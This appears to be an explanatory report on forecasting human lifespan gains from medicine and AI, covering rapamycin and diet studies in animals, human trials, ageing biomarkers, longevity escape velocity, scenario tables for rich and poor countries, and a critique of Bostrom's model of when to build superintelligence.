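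Rapamycin has extended lifespan in mice more than any other single drug. Transplant patients take it to prevent organ rejection. It blocks mTOR, a protein that makes cells grow when food is plentiful. At the highest dose tested, it raised median lifespan by 23% in male mice and 26% in females. Adding acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch, raised the gain in males to 29%.

These gains came from mice that started rapamycin at nine months. Among mice that started the same dose at 20 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people, the gain was 11% for males and 15% for females, according to the study results compiled in *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026). That is about half the benefit, but it is encouraging for people who are already middle-aged.

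Amodei claims more than this in his essay, which refers to drugs that raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50%. The programme's figures are for median lifespan in mice. In its first rapamycin study, the drug extended the lifespans of the longest-lived mice by only 9 to 14%, according to the physician Peter Attia. The best drug results since then reach the lower part of Amodei's range, but only for median lifespan. In 2025, rapamycin combined with the cancer drug trametinib raised median lifespan by 27% in males and 35% in females.

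Some larger figures come from comparisons with untreated mice that died young, which can easily make a drug look impressive. In one study in Lamming's table, rapamycin lengthened the lives of male mice by 43%, but the untreated males had a median lifespan of only 509 days. In another, untreated males lived 954 days and rapamycin had no significant effect. The two studies also used different doses and starting ages.

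Gains of 25 to 50% are more typical of severe food restriction and of inherited mutations. In genetically varied female mice, a 20% cut in food raised median lifespan by 18%, and a 40% cut raised it by 36% (Di Francesco et al., *Nature*, 2024). Mutations that block growth hormone typically add 20 to 40%, but the mice have them from conception. In one such strain, the Ames dwarf mouse, six weeks of growth hormone injections early in life cancelled the lifespan gain.

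Two long experiments on food restriction in rhesus monkeys had conflicting results. At the University of Wisconsin, monkeys on a normal diet died at about 1.8 times the rate of those that ate less. At the National Institute on Aging, restriction had some health benefits but did not lengthen life. To explain the conflict, Austad and colleagues point to differences in diet and design. The comparison monkeys in Wisconsin were heavier than those at the National Institute on Aging, so part of the benefit in Wisconsin may have come from avoiding excess weight.

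Even if people responded exactly as the mice on 40% less food did, American life expectancy would rise from 79 to about 107. No experiment appears to have doubled the lifespan of normal, healthy mice.

### Why the gains may shrink in people

Single mutations can double the lifespan of the worm that Zhang and Gems studied, but mutations in mice typically add much less. De Grey offers an evolutionary explanation for the effects of food restriction. An animal that can slow its ageing during a famine can breed when food returns. Famines last about as long for a mouse as for a human, so de Grey concluded that food restriction would add a similar number of months to the lives of long-lived and short-lived species.

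This theory changes the forecast for people. The mice that ate 40% less lived about nine months longer. The same proportional gain would add 28 years to a person's life, while the same absolute gain would add nine months.

Some people in Ecuador have an inherited insensitivity to growth hormone, much like that of one strain of long-lived mice, so they provide a partial test of whether the mouse results apply to humans. They rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they don't live noticeably longer than their relatives, partly because many die from accidents or alcohol.

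Mice and people also tend to die of different causes. About 80% of the mice in the Interventions Testing Program die of cancer, and rapamycin slows cell growth. If it extends their lives mainly by delaying cancer, people would gain much less, since a complete cure for cancer would add only about three years. The evidence is mixed. In mice killed for examination at 22 months, rapamycin had reduced nine of ten kinds of age-related tissue change, five of them significantly, including changes in the heart and tendons. But a large study of another strain concluded that the drug mostly affected cancer and left the rate of ageing unchanged.

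The most useful new result comes from marmosets, small monkeys that age about as fast as dogs. In a trial of 66 middle-aged marmosets, those given rapamycin lived 15% longer than controls, according to preliminary results that Lamming cites. That is about a year and a half for an animal that lives perhaps ten years. Rapamycin adds at most about eight months to a mouse's life, though that is a larger proportional gain. A 15% gain in people would add about 12 years. A trial in pet dogs, designed to detect a 9% gain, is still under way.

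### Trials in people

**Eating less.** In the CALERIE trial, about 220 healthy, non-obese adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by 25% for two years. The dieters cut about 12%. Their blood pressure and cholesterol improved, but the trial was far too short to measure any effect on lifespan. Austad and colleagues think calorie restriction can help only the few people who can keep it up for years.

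**Rapamycin.** In older adults, six weeks of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved the response to a flu vaccine. A later trial of a related drug found fewer laboratory-confirmed respiratory infections but no reduction in illness with symptoms. In the 48-week PEARL trial, weekly rapamycin did not reduce fat around the organs, the trial's main goal, although women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. In a 13-week trial of 40 sedentary adults, those on rapamycin benefited less from an exercise programme than those on a placebo.

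Rapamycin can also raise blood sugar and blood fats and make infections more likely. Laboratory mice largely escape these harms because they live in clean cages and rarely get clogged arteries. At least 18,000 people still take the drug to slow ageing, under the care of private doctors. One of these doctors, who treated about 1,500 patients, estimated that it doubled their risk of bacterial infection. No completed trial has been large or long enough to show whether rapamycin prevents deaths.

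**Metformin**, a cheap diabetes drug, is the subject of the best-known proposal for a trial against ageing, called TAME. Its planners agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration that the trial would measure how long people stay free of several common diseases of old age. After nearly a decade they still haven't raised the roughly $50 million they need, partly because companies have little to gain from testing a drug without a patent. The case for metformin has also weakened. The Interventions Testing Program could not confirm that metformin alone lengthens the lives of mice. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, people assigned to metformin had almost the same death rate after 21 years as those assigned to a placebo.

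**Partial reprogramming.** In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into one like those of an early embryo. Partial reprogramming switches on some of these genes briefly to try to make a cell younger without changing its type. In a 2024 study, Macip and colleagues gave three of the genes to 124-week-old mice. Median remaining life rose from about 9 weeks to 18.5, a gain of 109%, but total lifespan rose by only about 7% because the mice were already so old.

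The first human trial uses the same three genes to treat damaged optic nerves. In April 2026 a doctor injected the therapy, ER-100, into the eye of a man with advanced glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). A virus carries the genes into the cells, and they switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic, in this case for eight weeks. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that three people had received the therapy by October. Life Biosciences, which developed it, found no serious side effects after 56 days. In two of the three patients, at least 28% of the points in a standard visual field test improved noticeably.

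The trial has no comparison group, and scores on this test vary from day to day and tend to improve with practice. The company has moved on to a dose three times as high. The eye is a favourable place to start because it is small and nearly sealed off from the rest of the body. *Is Aging a Failure to Resolve?* warns that reprogramming that goes too far can make cells lose their identity or turn cancerous. A treatment for the whole body would have to avoid this in trillions of cells. According to *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction*, there is no clinical evidence yet that reprogramming can rejuvenate a whole person.

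### How long proof would take

A drug that lowers the slope barely changes the death rate at first. If b halves on the day treatment starts, the death rate is about 4% lower than it would have been after one year, 20% lower after five and 36% lower after ten. With the earlier formula for the number of deaths a trial needs, this gives the approximate length of a trial with 10,000 people:

| Drug's effect | Age at start | Years needed to show fewer deaths |
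|---|---|---|
| Halves b | 65 | 7 |
| Halves b | 50 | 10 |
| Cuts b by a tenth | 65 | 18 |

Austad and colleagues expect such studies to take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is realistic for a drug with a modest effect. If a drug were powerful enough to justify Amodei's forecast, studies would show a benefit in seven to ten years, though not at ages nobody had reached. Checking for slow-developing side effects could take longer.

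Researchers could test drugs faster with a biomarker that shows within months whether a drug slows ageing. For the biomarker to serve as a surrogate endpoint, the size of its change has to predict the size of the change in deaths, including deaths caused by side effects, in trials of several different treatments. Predicting death isn't enough, since grey hair does that fairly well but dyeing it doesn't lengthen life. Blood pressure works reasonably well as a surrogate, based on many trials of many drugs that measured both blood pressure and deaths.

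No ageing biomarker can meet the standard yet, because researchers would need to check it against a treatment shown to slow human ageing, and there isn't one. AI could start searching for candidates immediately. For example, UK Biobank has stored blood taken from about 500,000 people in 2006–10 and tracks their health, so a model could learn which substances in the blood predict slow ageing. The data would not show whether changing those substances with a drug lengthens life. The first effective drug would still need a long trial, but trials of later drugs could use any marker it confirmed.

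### How well ageing clocks work

Most current biomarkers are "ageing clocks", statistical models that estimate a person's biological age, often from epigenetic marks in blood. They predict illness and death better than actual age does, according to Kushner and colleagues. But some of the markers they use are not specific to ageing. The blood protein GDF-15, for example, also rises in people with cancer, heart disease or kidney disease.

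CALERIE shows how hard the clocks are to interpret. When Waziry and colleagues tested stored blood from the trial, DunedinPACE, which estimates the speed of ageing, showed a slowing of 2 to 3% in people who ate less, but two clocks that estimate biological age showed no change. Even if DunedinPACE is accurate, the size of the benefit is unclear. Lowering b by 2.5% from age 50 would add about eight months of life, but Waziry and colleagues suggested that the slowing on DunedinPACE corresponds to a 10 to 15% lower risk of death, which would add 1.2 to 1.8 years.

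Austad and colleagues compare an ageing clock to a car's odometer, which shows how far the car has gone. To see whether a drug slows ageing, researchers would have to read the clock twice, years apart. Austad's team proposes looking instead for a "speedometer", a measurement that differs between normal and slow-ageing animals of the same age. Their candidates are the dozen changes that long-lived mice share. A mouse lifespan study takes three to four years and costs $100,000 to $300,000, while testing for these changes takes about eight months and might cost a twentieth as much.

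Machine learning has given this idea some support. Badenoch and colleagues measured about 1,000 substances in the blood of year-old mice given one of four drugs or a restricted diet. They trained a model on four of the five treatments and used it to predict the effect of the fifth. In males, it correctly predicted longer life for all five. It also predicted longer life for females on 17α-estradiol and canagliflozin, which don't extend female lifespan. Canagliflozin shortened it when treatment began at 16 months. Austad and colleagues interpret the female result as a sign that some of the chemical changes are common to both sexes. But this is a serious failure for a surrogate endpoint, because a regulator relying on the model would have approved a drug that can shorten lives.

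Too few drugs are known to extend lifespan in mice for AI to learn from. Experts who nominate drugs for the Interventions Testing Program are right less than a fifth of the time, and Austad and colleagues see no evidence that language models do better. Superhuman research AI could produce the missing data fairly cheaply. A thousand lifespan studies would cost $100 million to $300 million, less than developing one typical drug, and would finish within about four years if run side by side. They would teach AI a great deal about ageing in mice, but human trials would still be needed to show how much of it applies to people.

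### Longevity escape velocity

De Grey introduced the idea of escape velocity in the 2004 paper, under the name "actuarial escape velocity". Suppose that medical progress cuts the death rate at every age by a fraction r each year. A person now aged x will, after t years, have a death rate of

a × exp(b × x) × exp((b − r) × t)

Growing older raises a person's risk of death by b a year, and medical progress lowers it by r. If r exceeds b, the risk falls as the person ages, and their remaining life expectancy grows. De Grey put the threshold at about 10% a year, close to the 9% that b = 0.09 implies.

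Reaching the threshold would help the young far more than the old. If r equalled b, each person's annual risk of death would stay constant. A 50-year-old American, with a risk of 0.39%, would live another 256 years on average, while a 90-year-old, with a risk of 13.8%, would live about seven. For this reason, de Grey argued that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

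In this argument, treatments for ageing can improve in stages. De Grey supposed that a first generation of treatments would add 30% to healthy lifespan, or about 20 years. Researchers would then have 20 years to produce a second generation, which would give them time to produce a third. The treatments would have to repair damage in people who were already middle-aged, since a drug that only slowed further damage would help them less. Each new generation would have to treat whatever was still killing people who had received the last one, and people would need access to it. This progress would also have to continue indefinitely.

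Steps of 20 years are plausible if research AI works as its advocates expect, because with much faster thinking, a treatment that succeeds on the third attempt might take 10 to 18 years to develop. The first step is the weak point, because giving a 50-year-old about 20 more years would mean roughly halving b, and no drug has come close to that in people. The same drug would give a 70-year-old only about six years, probably too few to live until the next one is ready.

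De Grey's own milestone also remains distant. He thought that, with about $100 million a year, scientists would probably be able to triple the remaining life of mice already two-thirds of the way through a normal lifespan within ten years. His programme never received that much money. More than 20 years after his prediction, rapamycin started at 20 months lengthens the remaining life of mice by about a third to a half.

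Demographers object mainly to the size of the required change. Olshansky and colleagues, whose 2024 study Attia summarises, calculated that death rates at every age would have to fall by 9.5% to raise Japanese men's life expectancy from 82 to 83. For a one-year gain among women, the required fall was 20.3%, about twice what the Gompertz rule gives. Escape velocity would need a cut of roughly this size every year, whereas death rates among older people in rich countries have lately fallen by 1 to 2% a year. Olshansky and colleagues also calculated that for Japanese women to live to 110 on average, about 70% would have to reach 100 and 6% would have to reach 150, nearly 30 years beyond the human record.

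These objections show that present trends don't lead to escape velocity. De Grey agrees, since his argument depends on treatments to repair ageing that don't exist yet. Kurzweil's date of about 2032 leaves roughly five years to develop and test the first of these treatments and get it to patients. A trial would need longer than that to show that a drug that halved the rate of ageing prevented deaths among 65-year-olds.

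## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Better medical decisions and wider use of existing drugs could plausibly add two or three years to life expectancy in a rich country, and curing the major diseases could add about four more. A drug that halved the speed of ageing could add more than 20 years on top of that, but nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in people. A forecast therefore depends mostly on a judgement about whether ageing can be slowed, and by how much.

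### How to combine the gains

Most estimates of how much one kind of medicine could extend life start from today's death rates, so a forecaster can't add them up. Suppose heart disease causes 20 of every 100 deaths. Wider use of existing drugs might prevent half of those 20, and a new cure might prevent 80%. Adding the two gives 10 + 16 = 26 deaths prevented, which is more than the disease causes. A correct forecast multiplies the fractions of deaths that remain. Half of the 20 deaths remain after the existing drugs, and a fifth of those remain after the cure, so 2 deaths are left.

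The same method works for the overall death rate if each cut is a share of the risk that remains after the earlier ones. For example, successive cuts of 8%, 15% and 30% leave

0.92 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.55

of today's death rate. The total cut is 45%, not the 53% that addition would give, and the Gompertz rule converts it into 6.7 years.

Slower ageing needs a separate calculation because it changes how steeply death rates rise with age. It also makes every other gain larger. Halving all death rates adds 7.7 years when they double every 7.7 years of age, but it would add 15.4 if ageing ran at half speed. A 50-year-old who would otherwise live to 82 on average would live to 88 with the three cuts alone, to 101 with only a drug that halved the speed of ageing from age 50, and to 112 with both. The combined gain is 30 years, compared with 25 if the separate gains are added together.

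### Four scenarios for a rich country

The table applies this to the United States, where life expectancy was 79.0 years in 2024. Each row includes the gains in the rows above it, and the dates assume that superhuman clinical AI and superhuman research AI both arrive in 2028.

| Scenario | Cut in the remaining death rate | Total cut | Years added | Earliest plausible date | Assumption most likely to fail |
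|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better clinical decisions | 8% | 8% | 0.9 | 2032 | The patients saved go on to live for many years |
| Plus wider use of known treatments | 15% | 22% | 2.7 | 2036 | People keep taking their drugs |
| Plus cures for major diseases | 30% | 45% | 6.7 | 2038 | Trials take half as long as they do now |
| Plus slower ageing | Slope halved from age 50 | 45% at age 50, 86% at age 80 | About 30 | First drug about 2040, full effect about 2080 | A drug can halve the speed of human ageing |

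The cuts are judgements based on the evidence for each kind of medicine. Missed diagnoses may contribute to 12% of American deaths, but many of those patients were already very ill, so the first row includes half of that share, plus 2% for earlier detection. The 15% cut assumes better control of blood pressure and cholesterol and wider use of weight-loss drugs, with many patients still stopping treatment. The 30% cut starts from an 80% fall in deaths from cancer, heart disease and stroke, which cause nearly half of American deaths. That would cut deaths by about 38% today, but the forecast uses 30% because existing drugs would already have prevented some of those deaths and many of the people saved would be very old.

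The dates in the table are early. Kaiser Permanente, a single, well-run organisation, took eight years to get most of its patients' high blood pressure under control. Under today's trial rules, the cures would arrive about eight years later than listed. Even a very strong drug against ageing would need a trial of seven to ten years to show that it prevents deaths.

The gain in the last row depends heavily on how well the drug works and when people start it. If the drug slowed ageing by a quarter instead of a half, the total gain would be about 15 years. Someone already 70 when it went on sale would also gain about 15 years, even with the full effect and all the cures. Thirty extra years would bring American life expectancy to about 109, so reaching Amodei's 150 would require treatments that also reverse ageing, or that people start in childhood.

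### The same scenarios for a poor country

The Gompertz rule fits poorly where many deaths happen in early childhood. For a country with sub-Saharan Africa's average death rates, a better method is to start with the 21.6-year gap between the region's life expectancy, about 60, and that of the richest countries, and estimate how much of the gap each change would close.

| Scenario | What changes | Years added | Earliest plausible date | Assumption most likely to fail |
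|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better clinical decisions | A tenth of avoidable deaths prevented | 2 | 2035 | Clinics stock the drugs that the AI prescribes |
| Plus wider use of known treatments | 44% of avoidable deaths prevented | 9.5 | 2045 | Somebody pays for staff, drugs and hospitals |
| Plus new vaccines and cures | Half of the remaining gap from infections and childbirth closed, adult death rates cut by 30% | 16 | 2050 | New drugs arrive within about ten years of rich countries |
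| Plus slower ageing | Slope halved from age 50 | About 37 | First drug about 2050, full effect about 2090 | People can get the drug for decades |

Known medicine adds over three times as much there as in the United States. Kruk and colleagues traced 44% of avoidable deaths to poor care or no care. AI could supply the missing medical judgement but not the money. Without that money, the country would gain about two years from AI that diagnoses patients perfectly.

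### Why official figures will lag, and why one average misleads

A cure that works immediately raises period life expectancy immediately, as the HIV drugs did in 1996 and 1997. A drug that slows ageing would take decades to have its full effect on that figure. If everyone over 50 started a drug in 2040 that halves the Gompertz slope, an 80-year-old in 2050 would have taken it for ten years and would have a death rate about 36% lower than without it. By the Gompertz rule, that would add about five years to life expectancy. Official US life expectancy in 2050 would then be around 84, even though people who started the drug at 50 would be on course to live to 101 on average.

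Period life expectancy would generally rise by about half a year each year after the launch. Slow uptake would delay the gain further. Statisticians who extended past trends would keep underestimating the gain and could not confirm its full size until the 2080s or 2090s.

A single average also hides two quite different outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to slower ageing, which would add 30 years, and otherwise expects all the cures, which would add 6.7, the average gain is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 6.7, or 11.4 years. The most likely gain is 6.7 years, and a pension fund that planned for 11 would be off by more than four years in either case. Extreme possibilities distort the average even more. A 1% chance of living for 1,400 years raises a person's average by about 13 years, more than all the cures in the American table.

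### Existing forecasts

Official projections assume that the future will resemble the recent past. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world life expectancy would rise from 73.3 years to about 77.4 in 2054, or roughly seven weeks a year. A scale that the Society of Actuaries published in 2021 for American pension plans is also cautious. It assumes that death rates will eventually fall by 1.35% a year up to age 62, 1.1% at age 80 and only 0.4% at age 95. If ageing slowed, death rates would instead fall most at the oldest ages.

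Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025), in *The Fiscal Frontier*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, modelled what AI might do to federal spending on older Americans. They supposed that AI would make death rates at every age fall by 2% or 3% a year. For comparison, the trustees of Social Security, the public pension system, assumed 0.74% in their main projection in 2023 and 1.24% in an alternative one. The Gompertz rule converts all four into years:

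| Projection | Yearly fall in death rates | Years added after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security trustees, main projection | 0.74% | 1.7 |
| Social Security trustees, alternative | 1.24% | 2.8 |
| Harris and colleagues, modest AI effect | 2% | 4.5 |
| Harris and colleagues, major AI effect | 3% | 6.8 |

The strongest AI case adds about as much by 2044 as the American table gives for cures, so it is close to the most medicine could do by then without slowing ageing. But Harris and colleagues chose the 2% and 3% figures as illustrations, not from evidence about AI. They defended the figures by pointing to Japan, where death rates fell by about 6% a year between 1948 and 1958. Japanese life expectancy was only a little over 50 in 1948, though, and much of the gain came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, which are now rare in rich countries.

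Longer lives would also cost governments money. With the 3% decline, 82.4 million Americans would be 65 or over by 2044, compared with 73.2 million in the trustees' projection. If death rates fell by 2% a year and nothing else changed, the annual deficit in 2044 would be larger by 0.9% of GDP. With the 3% decline, the deficit would shrink by 0.8% of GDP if AI made care cheaper and people needed less of it, but grow by 1.6% of GDP if care became cheaper and people used more. The model leaves out any extra tax revenue from AI-driven economic growth.

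Other forecasts concern maximum lifespan. In 2021 the statisticians Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery combined records of people who had lived past 110 with projections of how many more will reach that age. They used Bayesian methods to estimate a probability for each outcome instead of a single figure. They found it almost certain that someone will break Jeanne Calment's record of 122 by 2100, and estimated a 13% chance that someone will reach 130 by then.

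The forecast assumes that the risk of death past 110 stays near its present level of about 50% a year. At that level, a 110-year-old has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 130. If a treatment cut the yearly risk to 25%, the chance would be about one in 300. So we can infer little from the 13% about a world with drugs against ageing.

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Jay Olshansky that someone alive at the time would live to 150. Each put $150 into a fund and later added another $150, and the winner's heirs will collect the proceeds in 2150.

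### Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon

Forecasts of longer lives also affect arguments about how fast to develop AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so people would also die during a delay.

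His figure of 1,400 years appeared in headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026). It is an assumption in a model, and Bostrom has said he picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". He supposes that new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is 0.05 to 0.08% a year. If the risk stays constant, the average remaining life is 1 divided by the risk, just as someone rolling a die waits six rolls on average for a six. So

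1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

The range of risks gives an average lifespan of 1,250 to 2,000 years, but individual lifespans would vary widely. At a constant annual risk of 0.07%, about half of people would die within 1,000 years, and one in 20 would live for more than 4,000.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400 years if the launch succeeds and none if it kills everyone. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching raises average remaining life when

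(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. Bostrom stresses that this shows only when average life expectancy goes up, and that a 97% risk isn't therefore acceptable.

His next model adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the risk with it (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk from the launch. Average remaining life is highest if the launch happens when the risk from it has fallen to

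(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. The risk falls to that level after about eight months.

More complex versions of the model account for people who care less about the distant future, who value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth, or who expect life with superintelligence to be better as well as longer. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. For many parameter settings, the best strategy in his models is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

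### If the gain is smaller or comes later

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to other assumptions. The middle columns give the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching, first counting all years equally and then valuing each year 3% less than the one before. The last column gives the best delay in the example with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, again counting all years equally.

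| Benefit if the launch succeeds | Highest risk, all years equal | Highest risk, 3% discount | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, from the day of launch | 97% | 44% | 8 months |
| The same, but treatments arrive 20 years after launch | 95% | 21% | 10 months |
| The same, but treatments arrive 40 years after launch | 93% | 8% | 14 months |
| 20 extra years (60 in total) | 33% | 15% | 11 years |
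| 5 extra years (45 in total) | 11% | 5% | 21 years |

If superintelligence adds only five years of life, the best delay grows from eight months to 21 years. In the American table, every gain that doesn't come from slower ageing is under seven years, and the highest risk worth taking for a seven-year gain is 15%. So Bostrom's argument from length of life depends on superintelligence having a very large effect on ageing.

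If all years count equally, a 40-year wait for the benefit barely changes the highest acceptable risk, because the 37% of people who survived the wait would still have 1,400 years ahead of them. If future years are discounted at 3%, the same wait cuts the highest acceptable risk from 44% to 8%.

A better quality of life could also justify some risk, even if people lived no longer. If life after the launch were twice as good and five years longer, a risk of up to 56% would be worth taking, counting all years equally. But the case would then depend mainly on the claim that AI will make life much better, and evidence about medicine is of little use in judging that claim.

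In all of Bostrom's main models, the death rate falls on the day of the launch. But he argues in the same paper that AI slightly short of superintelligence probably won't reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must pass long trials and then reach billions of people. Superintelligence would face the same delays unless it could predict a drug's effects so well that regulators no longer required trials. These delays make the rows with late benefits more realistic than the first row.

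### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the calculation counts only people alive today. If superintelligence kills everyone, it also prevents every future generation from existing. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that Bostrom built much of his reputation on the importance of those future people. Haggstrom also argues that most people don't want what the model maximises, and that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and notes that the paper doesn't mention consent.

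Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it could be one part of a more complicated view. He has written other papers on future generations, and says the new one does not support any particular policy by itself.

Even a little concern for future people greatly lengthens the best delay. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the 20%-risk example for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. The best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and their life expectancy was still about 1,000 years. An earlier model that considers humanity as a whole also justifies taking much less risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble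 for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

Another reader argued that, by the same arithmetic, a 97% risk of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the gamble, since humanity would survive. Bostrom answers that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. That distinction is fair, but by making it he concedes that average life expectancy can't settle the question.

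The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average remaining life worldwide would rise by about four hours.

The objection most directly related to medicine is that people might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting much longer. Suppose people became confident that the rate of ageing-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of 5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years would now. But he gives this possibility only a short section and some extra tables, and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

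The advances in the American table strengthen this objection, because none of them obviously needs a system powerful enough to threaten everyone. If controllable research AI delivers them, they no longer count as a benefit of launching superintelligence, and waiting becomes safer. Bostrom would answer that civilisation could also collapse during the wait, through a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. That risk is real, but his basic model includes no explicit estimate of it.

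### Signs that would change the forecast

Overall life expectancy is a poor early sign. American death rates fell faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the strongest case of Harris and colleagues, partly because fewer people died of drug overdoses. Several more specific measurements would be better evidence:

- **Deaths in trials of clinical AI.** A trial of an early-warning system at four Korean hospitals should report in 2027. If it and others like it found 10% fewer deaths, the estimate for clinical decisions would go up. If trials with hundreds of thousands of patients found no difference, it would go down.
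- **Blood pressure control.** The rate is 21% in the United States and 23% worldwide. If it passed 50% in places where AI can prescribe, that would show that AI gets existing drugs to people and that people keep taking them.
- **Phase II results for AI-discovered drugs.** About 40% have passed, much like other drugs. A rate above 60% across at least 50 drugs would suggest that AI can tell which targets matter in a disease. Another 40% would mean that it mostly designs better molecules.
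- **Time from first human dose to approval.** It was 10 years in 2025. Cures by 2038 would require it to fall to about five.
- **Death rates at ages 75 to 84.** Western Europe's fell by about 1.4% a year in the 2010s. A steady fall of 3% would match the strongest Brookings case, while escape velocity would need about 9%.
- **Lifespan in animals.** Rapamycin started in late middle age lengthens the remaining life of mice by a third to a half. A drug that doubled it in several laboratories would make a strong human drug more plausible, especially if it also worked in dogs or marmosets.
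- **A benefit that grows with time.** In a human trial, an ordinary drug would lower the death rate by roughly the same percentage throughout, while a drug that halved the slope would lower it by more each year. A widening gap would be the first direct evidence of slower ageing in people, and would justify a much larger change to the forecast than anything else on this list.
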